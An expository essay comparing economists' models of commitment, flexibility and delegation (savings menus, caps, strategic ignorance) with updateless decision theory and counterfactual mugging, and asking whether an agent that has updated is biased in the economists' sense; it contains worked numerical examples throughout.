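# Economic Models of Commitment and Flexibility, and Their Limits for Updateless Agents

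## What are commitment and flexibility, and what is an updateless agent?

In economics, commitment means giving up options in advance. Someone who expects to choose badly later can make a *binding commitment* by removing some of the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Flexibility is the freedom to base a later choice on new information. The two conflict whenever the person will know more later but will also want something different.

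Decision theory, the study of rational choice, also studies agents that keep to an earlier plan without a lock or penalty. An *updateless agent* carries out the plan that was best according to its starting beliefs, even after it learns which situation it is in. It is similar enough to the economists' self-binding saver that results about one might hold for the other.

### A saver and a medical bill

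A lock would help someone who puts money aside every January and has usually spent it by June. One example is an account that pays nothing out before retirement. But in January the person can't know whether a medical bill will have arrived by June. If one has, the lock will keep them from paying it as well as from going on a spending spree.

Suppose that in a year without a medical bill, the saver would waste $30 from an unlocked account, by their own judgement in January. In a year with a bill, locking the account would do $200 of harm because the bill would go unpaid. If *p* is the chance of a bill, the lock saves 30(1 − *p*) dollars on average and costs 200*p* dollars. The saver should lock the money if *p* is below 30/230, or about 13 per cent, and leave it open otherwise.

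*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) gives the standard formal model of this saver, in which committing means removing future choices. The best plan removes every later choice if the later self will overspend and learn nothing new, and removes none if the later self will learn something and has no urge to overspend. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, where the later self has both new information and a *bias*, a fixed difference between what the two selves want in the same state of the world.

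The conflict also depends on who can observe the saver's circumstances. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could observe and verify them, the saver could write a contract that depended on them, such as one that allowed withdrawals only with a hospital invoice. That would give the January self everything it wanted. Information that a commitment can depend on in advance is called *contractible information*. The trade-off appears when only the later self has the information, because then nobody else can act on it.

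*Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (Dupas and Robinson, 2013) reports a field experiment in rural Kenya that tested something close to this story. Members of 113 local savings groups were all encouraged to save for health. Some received a metal box with a padlock and its key. For others, a programme officer kept the key and would open the box only at the shop where the saver was buying a preventive health product, such as a bednet. The box with the key raised health savings by 66 per cent, but the box without it made no difference for the average saver, which Dupas and Robinson attribute to people being unable to reach the money in an emergency. A third arrangement, roughly the contract with the hospital invoice, let the group's treasurer release savings for clinic fees and medicines, and it helped people cope with illness.

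The experiment is better evidence for the harm of losing flexibility than for the benefit of restricting spending. Only about 16 per cent of the sample had the inconsistent preferences over time that the economic account assumes. Restrictions on spending alone did not help even these people, who saved more only in a scheme that added credit and group pressure to make deposits. *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that some people want to bind themselves. Participants divided money between a freely accessible account and one with a penalty for early withdrawal. Raising the penalty sometimes increased deposits to the penalised account and never reduced them, which would be odd if everybody saw a penalty only as a drawback. The effect flattened when the penalised account also paid more interest. Beshears, Choi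 and colleagues take this as a sign that some participants had no self-control problem or were unaware of the one they had.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in March 2009, presents the case that most clearly separates updateless agents from others. The case involves Omega, a being that is always honest and can work out what a person would do in situations that never arise. In a version with smaller stakes than Nesov's, Omega tosses a fair coin. On Heads, it asks the agent for $100. On Tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on Heads. The agent knows and believes these rules, and will never meet Omega again. The coin has landed Heads, and Omega asks for the $100.

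Omega is a *predictor*, another party that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Predictors entered philosophy with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that contains $1,000. A demon has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

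Evaluating the agent's options in the mugging requires choosing which probabilities to use. A *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent holds before taking some given information into account. Here, it assigns one half each to Heads and Tails. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. The agent makes only one decision, on Heads, so there are two policies to compare.

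| Policy | Result on Heads | Result on Tails | Average from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse on Heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column gives each policy's *ex ante* value, which is its value judged from the prior, before the information arrives. For paying, this is ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450. In Nesov's version the prize was $10,000, so the ex ante value of paying was $4,950. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. If its forecast is right with probability *q* whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 500*q* − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better if *q* exceeds 55 per cent.

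An *updateful agent* chooses each act using its current beliefs, after conditioning on everything it has learned. Once it sees Heads, it gives Heads probability 1, so it refuses to pay $100 for nothing. Because Omega foresees this refusal, the agent gets nothing on Tails. An updateless agent also sees Heads and believes it, but still pays the $100 because it follows the better policy.

An updateful agent could use an ordinary commitment to make itself pay if it learned of the game before the toss. Nesov describes one such commitment, a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and does not get it. After Heads, paying Omega is then cheaper than refusing. But Nesov stipulates that the agent learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late for a contract, so whether it pays depends on how it reasons. The ex ante viewpoint may therefore be one the agent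 never occupied. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes this viewpoint as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point.

The same problem can arise without Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own payoffs reward him for stating his true belief. He also understands how Alice thinks, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he infers that a hidden card is High. She then loses nothing when she draws Low and a dollar when she draws High, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say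 one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Ex ante, she should therefore plan to keep the card hidden. But once she has drawn Low, hiding it costs her 25 cents, and she would have benefited from the plan only if she had drawn High.

### Updateless decision theory

The general theory followed in August 2009, when Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a procedure later called *updateless decision theory*. Dai asked what an artificial agent's decision algorithm should output, given an input that contains all its memories and sensory data. The proposal represents the possible worlds as programs that call this algorithm at various points. For each output it might give, the algorithm estimates how all those programs would run, and it gives the output with the best expected result. It still considers the worlds that its input has ruled out. In the mugging, an algorithm that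 has received "heads" pays because it still gives full weight to the money its answer brings in the program where the coin lands tails.

Dai's first version scored single outputs, but a revision in February 2010 scored whole policies so that the agent's responses to different observations would fit together. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces the choice of whole policies to 1994 work by the philosopher David Gauthier, and mentions a procedure similar to Dai's that another philosopher, Meacham, proposed in 2010.

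Despite its name, an updateless agent does learn from what it sees, and its policy may make its actions depend on every detail. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of red balls among those left, which is one half at first and four ninths if the first ball was red. An agent that updated by Bayes' rule would state the same numbers. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when how somebody treats the agent in one situation depends on what it would do in another.

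Choosing among policies is also not enough by itself. An agent that conditions on Heads before comparing the two policies will find that paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states formally that, to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose a rule and evaluate that rule without conditioning on its observations.

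Whether paying is rational is still disputed. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only do better, since "act on everything you have observed" is itself an available policy, and the agent will pick it wherever it is best. But "better" here means better ex ante. Someone who has seen Heads and cares only about the money still to come will answer that refusing leaves the agent $100 richer, and that the $1,000 exists only in a world that isn't real. Nesov granted that paying looks absurd from this position. The argument for paying has to assume that the agent should still decide from the earlier viewpoint after the coin has landed.

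### A digit of pi

Dai's procedure relied on a component that would estimate the consequences of each output, and Dai listed how it would work among the open problems. An agent with limited computing power can be unsure about mathematical facts as well as coin flips. It may know the definition of pi, which determines every digit, without knowing the 10,000th digit. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*.

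Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with such a digit. With the smaller stakes, Omega asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and pays $1,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that has not calculated the digit assigns each case a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is again worth $450 in expectation. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

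The sums are the same, but this case is harder to accept because the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd, whereas the coin could have landed Tails. Standard theory can hardly represent the problem. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it would never have held the prior of one half that makes paying look good. Only an agent that still has some thinking to do holds that prior, and it can gain new information by calculating, without observing anything.

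*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) gives the best argument for paying even so. Imagine an artificial agent that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi and must write a successor program that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the agent will collect the proceeds. The agent must decide only whether the successor should pay. Choosing a successor that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins the large prize if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that thinks the two equally likely will accept, so it writes a successor that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent would want a successor to pay, it is hard to see why it should want its own later self to do otherwise. Slepnev found this conclusion startling and asked whether there was any way to avoid it.

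Dai doubted that the problem was well defined. In the discussion under Nesov's second post, Dai asked whether one should also pay if the stake were the parity of the number 0, and how anybody would compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Dai argued that there is no objective answer and that the result depends on how the predictor happens to work. The difficulty goes away if Omega predicts what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can then run the agent's program on that input. The conflict remains, because the agent must still decide whether its policy should be based on its beliefs before the calculation or after it.

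### The two cases side by side

In both stories, an earlier viewpoint conflicts with a later one that knows more. In January, the saver wants to limit what can be spent in June, but won't know about the medical bill until then. Before the toss, the agent wants the $100 to be paid if the coin lands Heads, but only learns the result afterward. For the saver, economists can say how much of the later choice to leave open, given how strong the temptation is and how valuable the new information is.

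An updateless agent would benefit from a similar answer. It chooses the policy that is best according to some state of belief, but its beliefs change as it observes and calculates. If it fixes the policy very early, it relies on a prior that may be inaccurate. If it waits until it knows the digit of pi, it has lost the $450. It therefore has to decide which state of belief to judge policies from, and when to stop thinking and fix one. The question is whether it can use the economists' answers to make these decisions.

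## What do the economic models prove?

Amador and colleagues give their saver a fixed sum *y* to divide between spending in June, *c*, and savings for retirement, *k*. They treat the saver in January and the saver in June as two decision-makers, self-0 and self-1. Self-0 decides which ways of dividing the money will be available in June, and self-1 picks one.

A number θ, the *taste shock*, measures how much good money would do in June, so it is high if the medical bill arrives. Only self-1 learns θ, but self-0 knows how likely each value is. The average value of θ is 1.

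Self-0 values a division of the money at θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* convert dollars into benefit and each extra dollar adds less than the last. Self-1 values the same division at θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, self-1 gives the benefit of retirement savings 80 per cent of the weight that self-0 gives it. The two selves agree about the bill, and both want to spend more when θ is high. They disagree only about how much the future should count, and β does not depend on θ.

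Dividing self-1's formula by β gives (θ/β)*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*) and does not change which option ranks highest. So self-1 with a shock of θ makes the choice that self-0 would make with a shock of θ/β, and most of the results follow from this. If β is 0.8, for example, self-1 responds to an average shock of 1 as self-0 would respond to a shock of 1.25.

### Choosing a menu

With no interest, the saver can afford any division in which *c* + *k* is at most *y*. Economists call the set of these divisions the budget set. Self-0 commits by choosing a subset of it, called a menu, knowing that self-1 will take whichever item on the menu self-1 likes best.

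There are a great many possible menus, so Amador and colleagues restate the problem. Self-0 writes down a division (*c*(θ), *k*(θ)) for every possible shock, and must make sure that self-1 never prefers the division meant for some other shock θ′:

θ*U*(*c*(θ)) + β*W*(*k*(θ)) ≥ θ*U*(*c*(θ′)) + β*W*(*k*(θ′)) for all θ and θ′.

This incentive constraint is needed because nobody can check θ. If self-0 wants to allow extra spending only in a year with a medical bill, self-1 can act as though a bill had arrived when none has, so the plan must give self-1 no incentive to do so.

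Each division must also fit within the same sum *y*, so the saver cannot draw extra money in bad years and pay for it in good ones, as an insurance policy would allow. Amador and colleagues leave out insurance to study commitment alone, and because people may be able to buy an asset they can't sell early even where nobody sells this insurance.

### Two possible shocks

The simplest case has a low shock and a high one. In their 2003 working paper, Amador and colleagues work through an example in which θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, and both *U* and *W* take the form −1/*x*. If the saver has $100, Self-0 wants to spend $47.20 in June after the low shock and $52.30 after the high one.

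Self-0 could try a menu with these two options. After the high shock, self-1 takes the larger amount, as intended. After the low shock, self-1 would like to spend somewhat more than $47.20, but the only other option is about five dollars more. If the temptation is mild, that is too much, and self-1 takes the smaller amount. The menu then gives self-0 exactly what a contract on θ would, although θ is private. With these numbers, the menu works as long as β is at least √(2/3), or about 0.82.

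With a stronger temptation, self-1 takes the $52.30 after either shock. Self-0 can still get self-1 to choose differently after each shock, but only by making both amounts larger than self-0 wanted. At β = 0.75, the best menu offers about $48.40 and $53.20. After the low shock, raising the smaller amount makes it more acceptable to self-1, and raising the larger one makes it too extravagant even for self-1. Without restrictions, self-1 would have spent $50.80 after the low shock and $55.80 after the high one.

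When β is below 0.8/1.2, or 2/3, the best menu has only one option, which is to spend $50 and save $50 after either shock. Suppose that a menu has a smaller and a larger spending option, and that self-1 takes the smaller one after the low shock. Because 0.8/β is now more than 1.2, self-1 wants to spend more after the low shock than self-0 would after the high one. So if self-1 prefers the smaller option after the low shock, self-0 prefers it after either shock, and does better by taking the larger option off the menu. That leaves one division of the money for both shocks, and the best one is the one that suits the average shock of 1.

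Economists say that self-0 *bunches* the two cases. In general, the cut-off is θl/θh, the low shock divided by the high one. It does not depend on the shapes of *U* and *W*, and it depends on the probabilities only through the scaling that keeps the average shock at 1. Whether self-0 bunches the cases depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how far apart the shocks are. If θ could be 0.5 or 1.5, the cut-off would be 1/3, and self-0 would leave some choice open to a much more impatient self-1.

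### Why the highest shocks share one limit

Real circumstances vary by degrees, so Amador and colleagues then let θ take any value in a range. In this case, a menu can no longer give self-0 everything it wants, because the spending levels for neighbouring shocks differ only slightly and self-1 will always prefer the higher one.

One theorem is that if the shocks have an upper bound, the best menu always includes a minimum level of savings that binds for some of the highest shocks, so everyone above a certain θ gets the same division of the money. The people with the highest shocks are limited, even though their bills are the most urgent, because they want to spend more than self-0 would at any possible shock. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, and β is 0.9. Self-1 with a shock of 1.1 wants to spend as much as self-0 would with a shock of 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, which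 is above the maximum. The same is true of every shock above 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. As in the two-shock case, a menu that separates these people must let some of them spend more, and self-0 thinks they are already spending too much.

Bunching should in fact begin below 1.08. Suppose the spending limit were the amount that self-1 would choose with a shock of exactly 1.08. Self-0 would choose that amount only for a shock of 1.2, but everyone with a shock between 1.08 and 1.2 ends up there, and their average shock is 1.14. The limit is too generous for them as a group. It should come down until the amount that self-1 wants at the threshold θp is the amount that self-0 wants for the average shock above the threshold:

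θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp],

where the right-hand side is the average of all shocks of at least θp. In the example, θp/0.9 must equal (θp + 1.2)/2, so θp is about 0.98.

With the same $100 and the same *U* and *W* as before, the saver must keep at least $48.90 and so can spend at most $51.10. After about 55 per cent of the possible shocks, self-1 spends the full $51.10. After the rest, self-1 chooses freely and always spends somewhat more than self-0 would prefer. After the lowest shock, for instance, self-1 spends $48.50, while self-0 would have preferred $47.20. Self-0 accepts this overspending because spending still rises with need.

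If the temptation grows, the threshold falls and the required savings rise. At β = 0.8 the threshold reaches the lowest shock, and the saver has no choice left. A saver with only two possible shocks, 0.8 and 1.2, would still keep two options at the same β. So how much freedom to leave depends on how the shocks are spread within their range as well as on the range itself.

### When a minimum-savings rule is enough

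The result about the highest shocks leaves open what the menu should look like below the limit. Self-0 might do better by removing some of the moderate amounts too. Amador and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is not worth doing. Write *F*(θ) for the probability of a shock no higher than θ, and *f*(θ) for the density, which measures how common shocks close to θ are. The condition is that

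*G*(θ) = *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

increases with θ up to the threshold. If it does, the best menu is a minimum level of savings with complete freedom above it. If it does not, no minimum-savings rule is optimal.

To see why the condition makes sense, suppose self-1 can spend any amount up to $51, except that self-0 rules out everything between $49 and $50. Someone who would have spent $49.20 now spends $49, and someone who would have spent $49.80 now spends $50. Self-0 gains from the decreases in spending and loses from the increases. The gap is worthwhile only if the decreases are much more common, which requires a density that falls steeply across it.

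Where *f* is smooth, the condition holds as long as a 1 per cent increase in θ never reduces the density by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent, which is 11 per cent for β = 0.9 and 3 per cent for β = 0.5. The condition is therefore very easy to meet when temptation is weak. Any density that never falls meets it, including the uniform one in the example, and so do many standard distributions. The distributions that fail have sharp peaks. With just three possible shocks, it can even be best for self-0 to make self-1 waste some money after the middle shock, so that the option meant for that shock doesn't tempt self-1 after the others.

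The upper tail of the distribution can matter even more. Amador and colleagues consider a Pareto distribution, in which very large shocks are rare but have no upper bound. A larger value of its tail parameter, α, makes large shocks rarer. The average shock above any level *t* is *t* times α/(α − 1), while self-1's spending at *t* would suit a shock of *t*/β. If α is more than 1/(1 − β), the average is below *t*/β, so every limit is too high and should be lowered until there is no choice left. If α is less than 1/(1 − β), large shocks are common enough that no limit is worth having, and the best menu is the whole budget set. At β = 0.8 the dividing line is α = 5. Close to the line the two extremes are about equally good, so a small error does little harm, but a self-0 who badly misjudges how common emergencies are will choose the wrong extreme.

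Self-0 therefore needs to know the distribution. Amador and colleagues suggest that one could infer it from how people divide their money when nothing restricts them, provided one already knows *U*, *W* and β. This only works if the distribution describes how often each shock occurs. If it partly expresses how much self-0 cares about different situations, someone has to ask self-0 beforehand, which Amador and colleagues expect to be harder in practice.

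The main result extends to any finite number of periods with independent shocks and, under one particular form of *U*, to a saver whose income varies instead of their needs. Amador and colleagues obtain similar rules for people who can resist temptation with effort. A limit also helps these people by removing options they would otherwise have to struggle to resist. The rule is easy to put into practice, because in January the saver can put the required minimum into an asset that nobody can cash in before retirement.

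### From two selves to two people

All of these proofs still hold if the two selves are different people. Amador and colleagues apply them to a government that learns how useful public services are but likes spending more than its citizens do, and to a child who values schooling less than a parent does. In these cases, the results give conditions under which a simple spending cap or a minimum amount of schooling is the best rule.

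Economists were already studying the two-person problem under the name *delegation*. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. A principal has to decide how much freedom to give a delegate who knows more but has a bias. She cannot pay him to choose well, so she can only restrict what he may choose. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, treat the savings model as one application of this framework, alongside others such as tariff caps and fiscal rules.

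The standard example of delegation can be solved by hand. The best decision for the principal is a number *s*, the state, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the decision is *d*, she loses (*d* − *s*)². The delegate observes *s* but wants a decision higher by *b*, so his loss is (*d* − *s* − *b*)². The bias *b* has the same role as the gap between β and 1 in the savings model.

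If the principal ignores the delegate and fixes the decision in advance, she should choose ½. Her average loss is the variance of *s*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives the delegate complete freedom, he always chooses *s* + *b* and she loses *b*². Complete freedom is better for her than a fixed decision if *b* is less than √(1/12), about 0.29.

She can do better than either by letting the delegate choose anything up to a cap *m*. When *s* is below *m* − *b*, he gets the decision he wants and she loses *b*². When *s* is higher, he chooses *m* and she loses (*m* − *s*)². Her average loss is

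*L*(*m*) = *b*²(*m* − *b*) + ∫ (*m* − *s*)² d*s*, with *s* running from *m* − *b* to 1,

which works out at *b*²(*m* − *b*) + (1 − *m*)³/3 + *b*³/3. Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate *b*² − (1 − *m*)². The loss is smallest where the rate is zero, at *m* = 1 − *b*. Putting this value back into the formula gives

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + *b*³/3 + *b*³/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

For *b* = 0.2 the cap is at 0.8. The principal loses 0.083 with a fixed decision, 0.040 with complete freedom and 0.029 with the cap.

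| Bias *b* | Loss, fixed decision | Loss, complete freedom | Loss, cap at 1 − *b* | States in which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.3, a principal choosing only between fixing the decision and giving the delegate complete freedom would fix it, because complete freedom leads to a larger loss. A cap on the delegate's choice reduces her loss by about a third compared with fixing the decision, so his information is still worth using when his bias is too large for her to trust him completely.

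At *b* = 0.5 the cap falls to ½. Even in the lowest state, *s* = 0, the delegate wants a decision of ½, so he always chooses the cap. The principal might as well fix the decision herself, and for any larger bias she should. As in the savings model, the effect of the bias depends on its size relative to how much there is to learn. If *s* ranged over an interval twice as wide, the delegate's freedom would become worthless only at a bias of 1.

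The cap follows the same rule as the minimum savings level. When *b* is 0.2, the cap is 0.8. It binds in every state from 0.6 to 1, and the average of those states is also 0.8. In Ball and Gao's general form of this condition, the cap is the decision the principal would make if she knew only that the state was high enough for the cap to bind.

### How far the simple cap extends

The calculation compares different caps, but a principal could also leave gaps in the menu or let a lottery pick the decision. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) credit Melumad and Shibano with showing that the cap is the best rule that involves no chance, and prove that lotteries don't help either. Suppose the principal uses lotteries to lower the average decision by a small amount δ in the lowest states, which make up a share *x* of all states. She gains at most 2*b*δ*x*.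 To stop the delegate from claiming that the state is higher, she must also make the higher decisions riskier, which lowers her payoff by at least (2 − *x*)δ*x*. Since 2*b* is at most 1 and 2 − *x* is more than 1, she loses overall.

The simple cap depends on a bias that changes little from state to state. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that with enough disagreement the best rule can jump from one decision to another. Ball and Gao explain that when the bias varies strongly with the state, the best menu may contain just two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, solved the problem for any bias that varies continuously with the state.

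The best menu also depends on the number of possible states. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, keep the same losses but allow only a finite number of equally spaced states. The best menu is then a list of separate decisions, and the delegate almost never gets the one he most prefers. The gaps in the list keep him from compromising, much as the saver with two possible shocks had to choose between two amounts. As the number of states grows, the best menu approaches Holmström's interval.

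Anesi and Seidmann also found that the principal can be better off with a delegate who knows less. If *b* is again 0.2, a delegate who can only tell whether *s* is above or below ½ can be given a choice between 0.25 and 0.75. When *s* is in the lower half, he expects it to be 0.25 and would like a decision of 0.45, so he picks 0.25 because it is closer. When *s* is in the upper half, he picks 0.75. The principal would make both choices herself with the same information. Her loss is 1/48, or 0.021, compared with 0.029 for the fully informed delegate under the best cap. A delegate with finer information has more ways to bias the decision in his own favour, and preventing that can increase the principal's loss by more than the extra information reduces it.

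Whether the delegate is informed from the start also matters. Ball and Gao study a delegate who must make an effort to learn the state. If his bias is small, the principal should also forbid the decisions around the one he would make without learning anything, so that he is worse off if he stays uninformed. Under some assumptions about how much effort learning takes, she even prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one, because his bias lets her punish ignorance with less harm to herself.

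Finally, the principal has to bind herself as well as the delegate. If *b* = 0.2 and he chooses 0.5, she can work out that *s* is 0.3 and would want to change the decision to 0.3. If she kept the power to do this, he would have a reason to hide what he knows. Goltsman and colleagues calculate what happens when the delegate reports to a neutral mediator, who makes a recommendation that the principal is free to ignore. Even with the best possible mediator, she loses *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.053, which is more than the 0.040 she would lose by giving the delegate complete freedom. Her commitment is useful partly because it stops her from acting on what she learns from his choice.

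### Five assumptions

The advice to set a limit and leave the rest open depends on five assumptions.

1. **The shock distribution is known and correct.** The earlier decision-maker sets the limit by averaging over the shocks for which it will bind. If the probabilities are wrong, so is the limit, and in the Pareto case a large enough error turns complete freedom into no freedom.
2. **The bias is fixed and separate from the information.** The values of β and *b* are the same in every state. Learning about the medical bill changes what both selves want, but it is not the reason they disagree.
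3. **The information is not contractible.** Self-0 cannot make the menu depend on θ, as the contract with the hospital invoice would.
4. **Commitment works by removing options.** Self-0 can influence June only through the menu, or through a charge on some of its items where the rules allow exceptions at a cost. Self-1 then takes whatever self-1 likes best among the options that remain.
5. **No one else reacts to the commitment.** Locking the account doesn't make a medical bill more or less likely, and the model contains no rival whose behaviour the lock is meant to change. Self-0 can therefore judge each menu by what self-1 will do with it.

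## Is an agent that has updated biased in the economists' sense?

The economists' formulas for how tightly to restrain a later decision-maker assume that its bias is the same whatever it learns. In the mugging, the disagreement with the earlier plan comes from the learning itself, so the formulas don't show how tightly to restrain an agent that has updated. An agent that refuses to pay after Heads still resembles a saver who overspends in June, with the Tails outcome in the place of retirement, because each now prefers to depart from a plan that looked best earlier.

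### Hiding the shock and hiding the coin

Bias in the economists' sense causes disagreement even when the later decision-maker learns nothing. Suppose self-1 has to divide the $100 in June without knowing the shock θ, so that both selves use its average value of 1. With the same *U* and *W* as before, self-0 wants to spend $50. If β is 0.8, self-1 wants to spend about $52.80, because hiding θ doesn't change β. Similarly, a delegate who can't observe the state expects it to be ½ and wants a decision of ½ + *b*, while the principal wants ½.

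Suppose the coin in the mugging stays covered while the agent compares the two policies. Paying is worth $450 and refusing $0, as before the toss, so the earlier and later agents agree. They disagree only once the coin is uncovered and shows Heads, which changes the agent's probabilities but not how it values money.

The change can also come gradually. Suppose a friend who has seen the coin drops hints, so that the agent's credence in Heads, *h*, rises in steps from one half towards 1. At each step the agent asks which policy it would rather have, together with the forecast that Omega makes from that policy. By its current credence, the policy of paying is worth

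−100*h* + 1,000(1 − *h*) = 1,000 − 1,100*h*,

and refusing is worth nothing. Paying stays ahead until *h* exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

| Credence in Heads | Value of the paying policy | Fall from its ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +$450 | $0 |
| 0.70 | +$230 | $220 |
| 0.90 | +$10 | $440 |
| 10/11 | $0 | $450 |
| 0.95 | −$45 | $495 |
| 1.00 | −$100 | $550 |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure of Heads still prefers the policy that the prior favoured. The probability of Heads at which its preference switches depends on the stakes. With Nesov's original prize of $10,000, it would be 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

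The last column equals 1,100(*h* − ½), so the gap between the two valuations measures how much the agent has learned. In the delegation model, the bias *b* and the range of the state are separate inputs, so one can hold the range fixed and ask what happens as *b* grows. Here the gap is necessarily large for an agent that knows the coin landed Heads and small for one that knows nothing about the coin, so there is no separate *b* to weigh against the value of the information.

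One candidate for β in the mugging is the weight the agent gives to a dollar on Tails relative to a dollar on Heads, which is (1 − *h*)/*h*. Unlike the saver's β, which is fixed, this weight changes with every hint. It starts at 1, has fallen to 1/10 when the agent changes sides, and reaches 0 when the agent is certain of Heads. Hints of Tails would have raised it above 1.

A more basic problem is that economists define bias by comparing what the two decision-makers want in the same state. Considering Heads alone, the earlier agent also prefers losing nothing to losing $100, so by this definition the bias is zero. A principal should give an unbiased delegate complete freedom, since her loss from doing so is *b*², where *b* is the bias. Yet an updateful agent with complete freedom refuses to pay on Heads and earns $0 on average, when it could have earned $450. Allowing the bias to vary from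 state to state, as Alonso and Matouschek do, doesn't help, because their model still compares the two parties within each state, and the earlier agent wants to pay on Heads only for what that brings on Tails.

Learning doesn't always create a disagreement, either. In Dai's example of the urn, the original policy still looks best after every draw.

### A smoker who would rather not know

An updateful agent would do better in the mugging if it had to answer before seeing the coin. Economists have found a similar advantage in ignorance for people with present bias. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied someone who can consume a good that affects their later welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is but can learn more about it at no cost. If they can't commit to what they will consume and learn in future, they may stop learning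 before they know the size of the effect.

A smoker with a β of ½ shows how this can happen. Tomorrow a friend will offer the smoker a cigarette that gives 10 units of pleasure. It will later do either 12 or 32 units of damage to the smoker's health, with equal chance. The smoker can look up the amount of damage today, but not tomorrow. Today, the pleasure and the damage are both in the future, so the smoker weighs them equally and would rather not smoke in either case. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, so the smoker will count only half the damage.

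If the smoker doesn't look it up, the expected damage is 22. Half of that is 11, which is more than 10, so the smoker refuses the cigarette. If the smoker looks it up and the damage is 12, half of it is only 6, so the smoker accepts and ends up 2 units worse off by today's judgement. If the damage is 32, the smoker refuses, as an uninformed smoker would. Looking it up therefore leaves the smoker 1 unit worse off on average.

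This smoker was biased all along. Staying uninformed doesn't remove the bias, but it preserves a belief that leads even a biased person to make the right choice. Without the bias, the smoker could read anything about the damage and still refuse to smoke. The agent in the mugging had no such underlying bias. Before the toss it would have chosen to pay, and learning the result was enough to change its mind.

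Both the smoker and the updateful agent could use a binding commitment instead of staying ignorant. The smoker could arrange to have no access to the cigarette and then safely read about the damage. With Nesov's contract, an updateful agent could look at the coin and still pay, whereas an updateless agent needs neither a commitment nor ignorance.

The two cases also differ in who benefits. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all of the person's selves than the equilibrium in which the person learns everything. This is stronger than the result for the smoker, who will wish tomorrow that they had looked up the damage. Requiring that every self benefit avoids choosing one self's preferences over another's. Paying in the mugging doesn't meet this standard, because the agent that sees Heads loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

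### Who collects the gain

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) distinguishes cases by who benefits. In *all-upside* cases, an agent does better, by its own judgment when it acts, if it decides from an earlier point of view. In *mixed-upside* cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real.

Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn its forecast. The contents of the closed box then look settled, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever they are. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by simpler reasoning that an agent that reasons this way will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed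 box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides to take only the closed box, and doesn't let the simulation change its mind, gets $1,000,000.

The agent that takes one box collects the million itself. In the mugging, the policy of paying is a gain only under some priors. An agent that started out 95 per cent sure of Heads would have valued the policy at −$45 and would not have adopted it.

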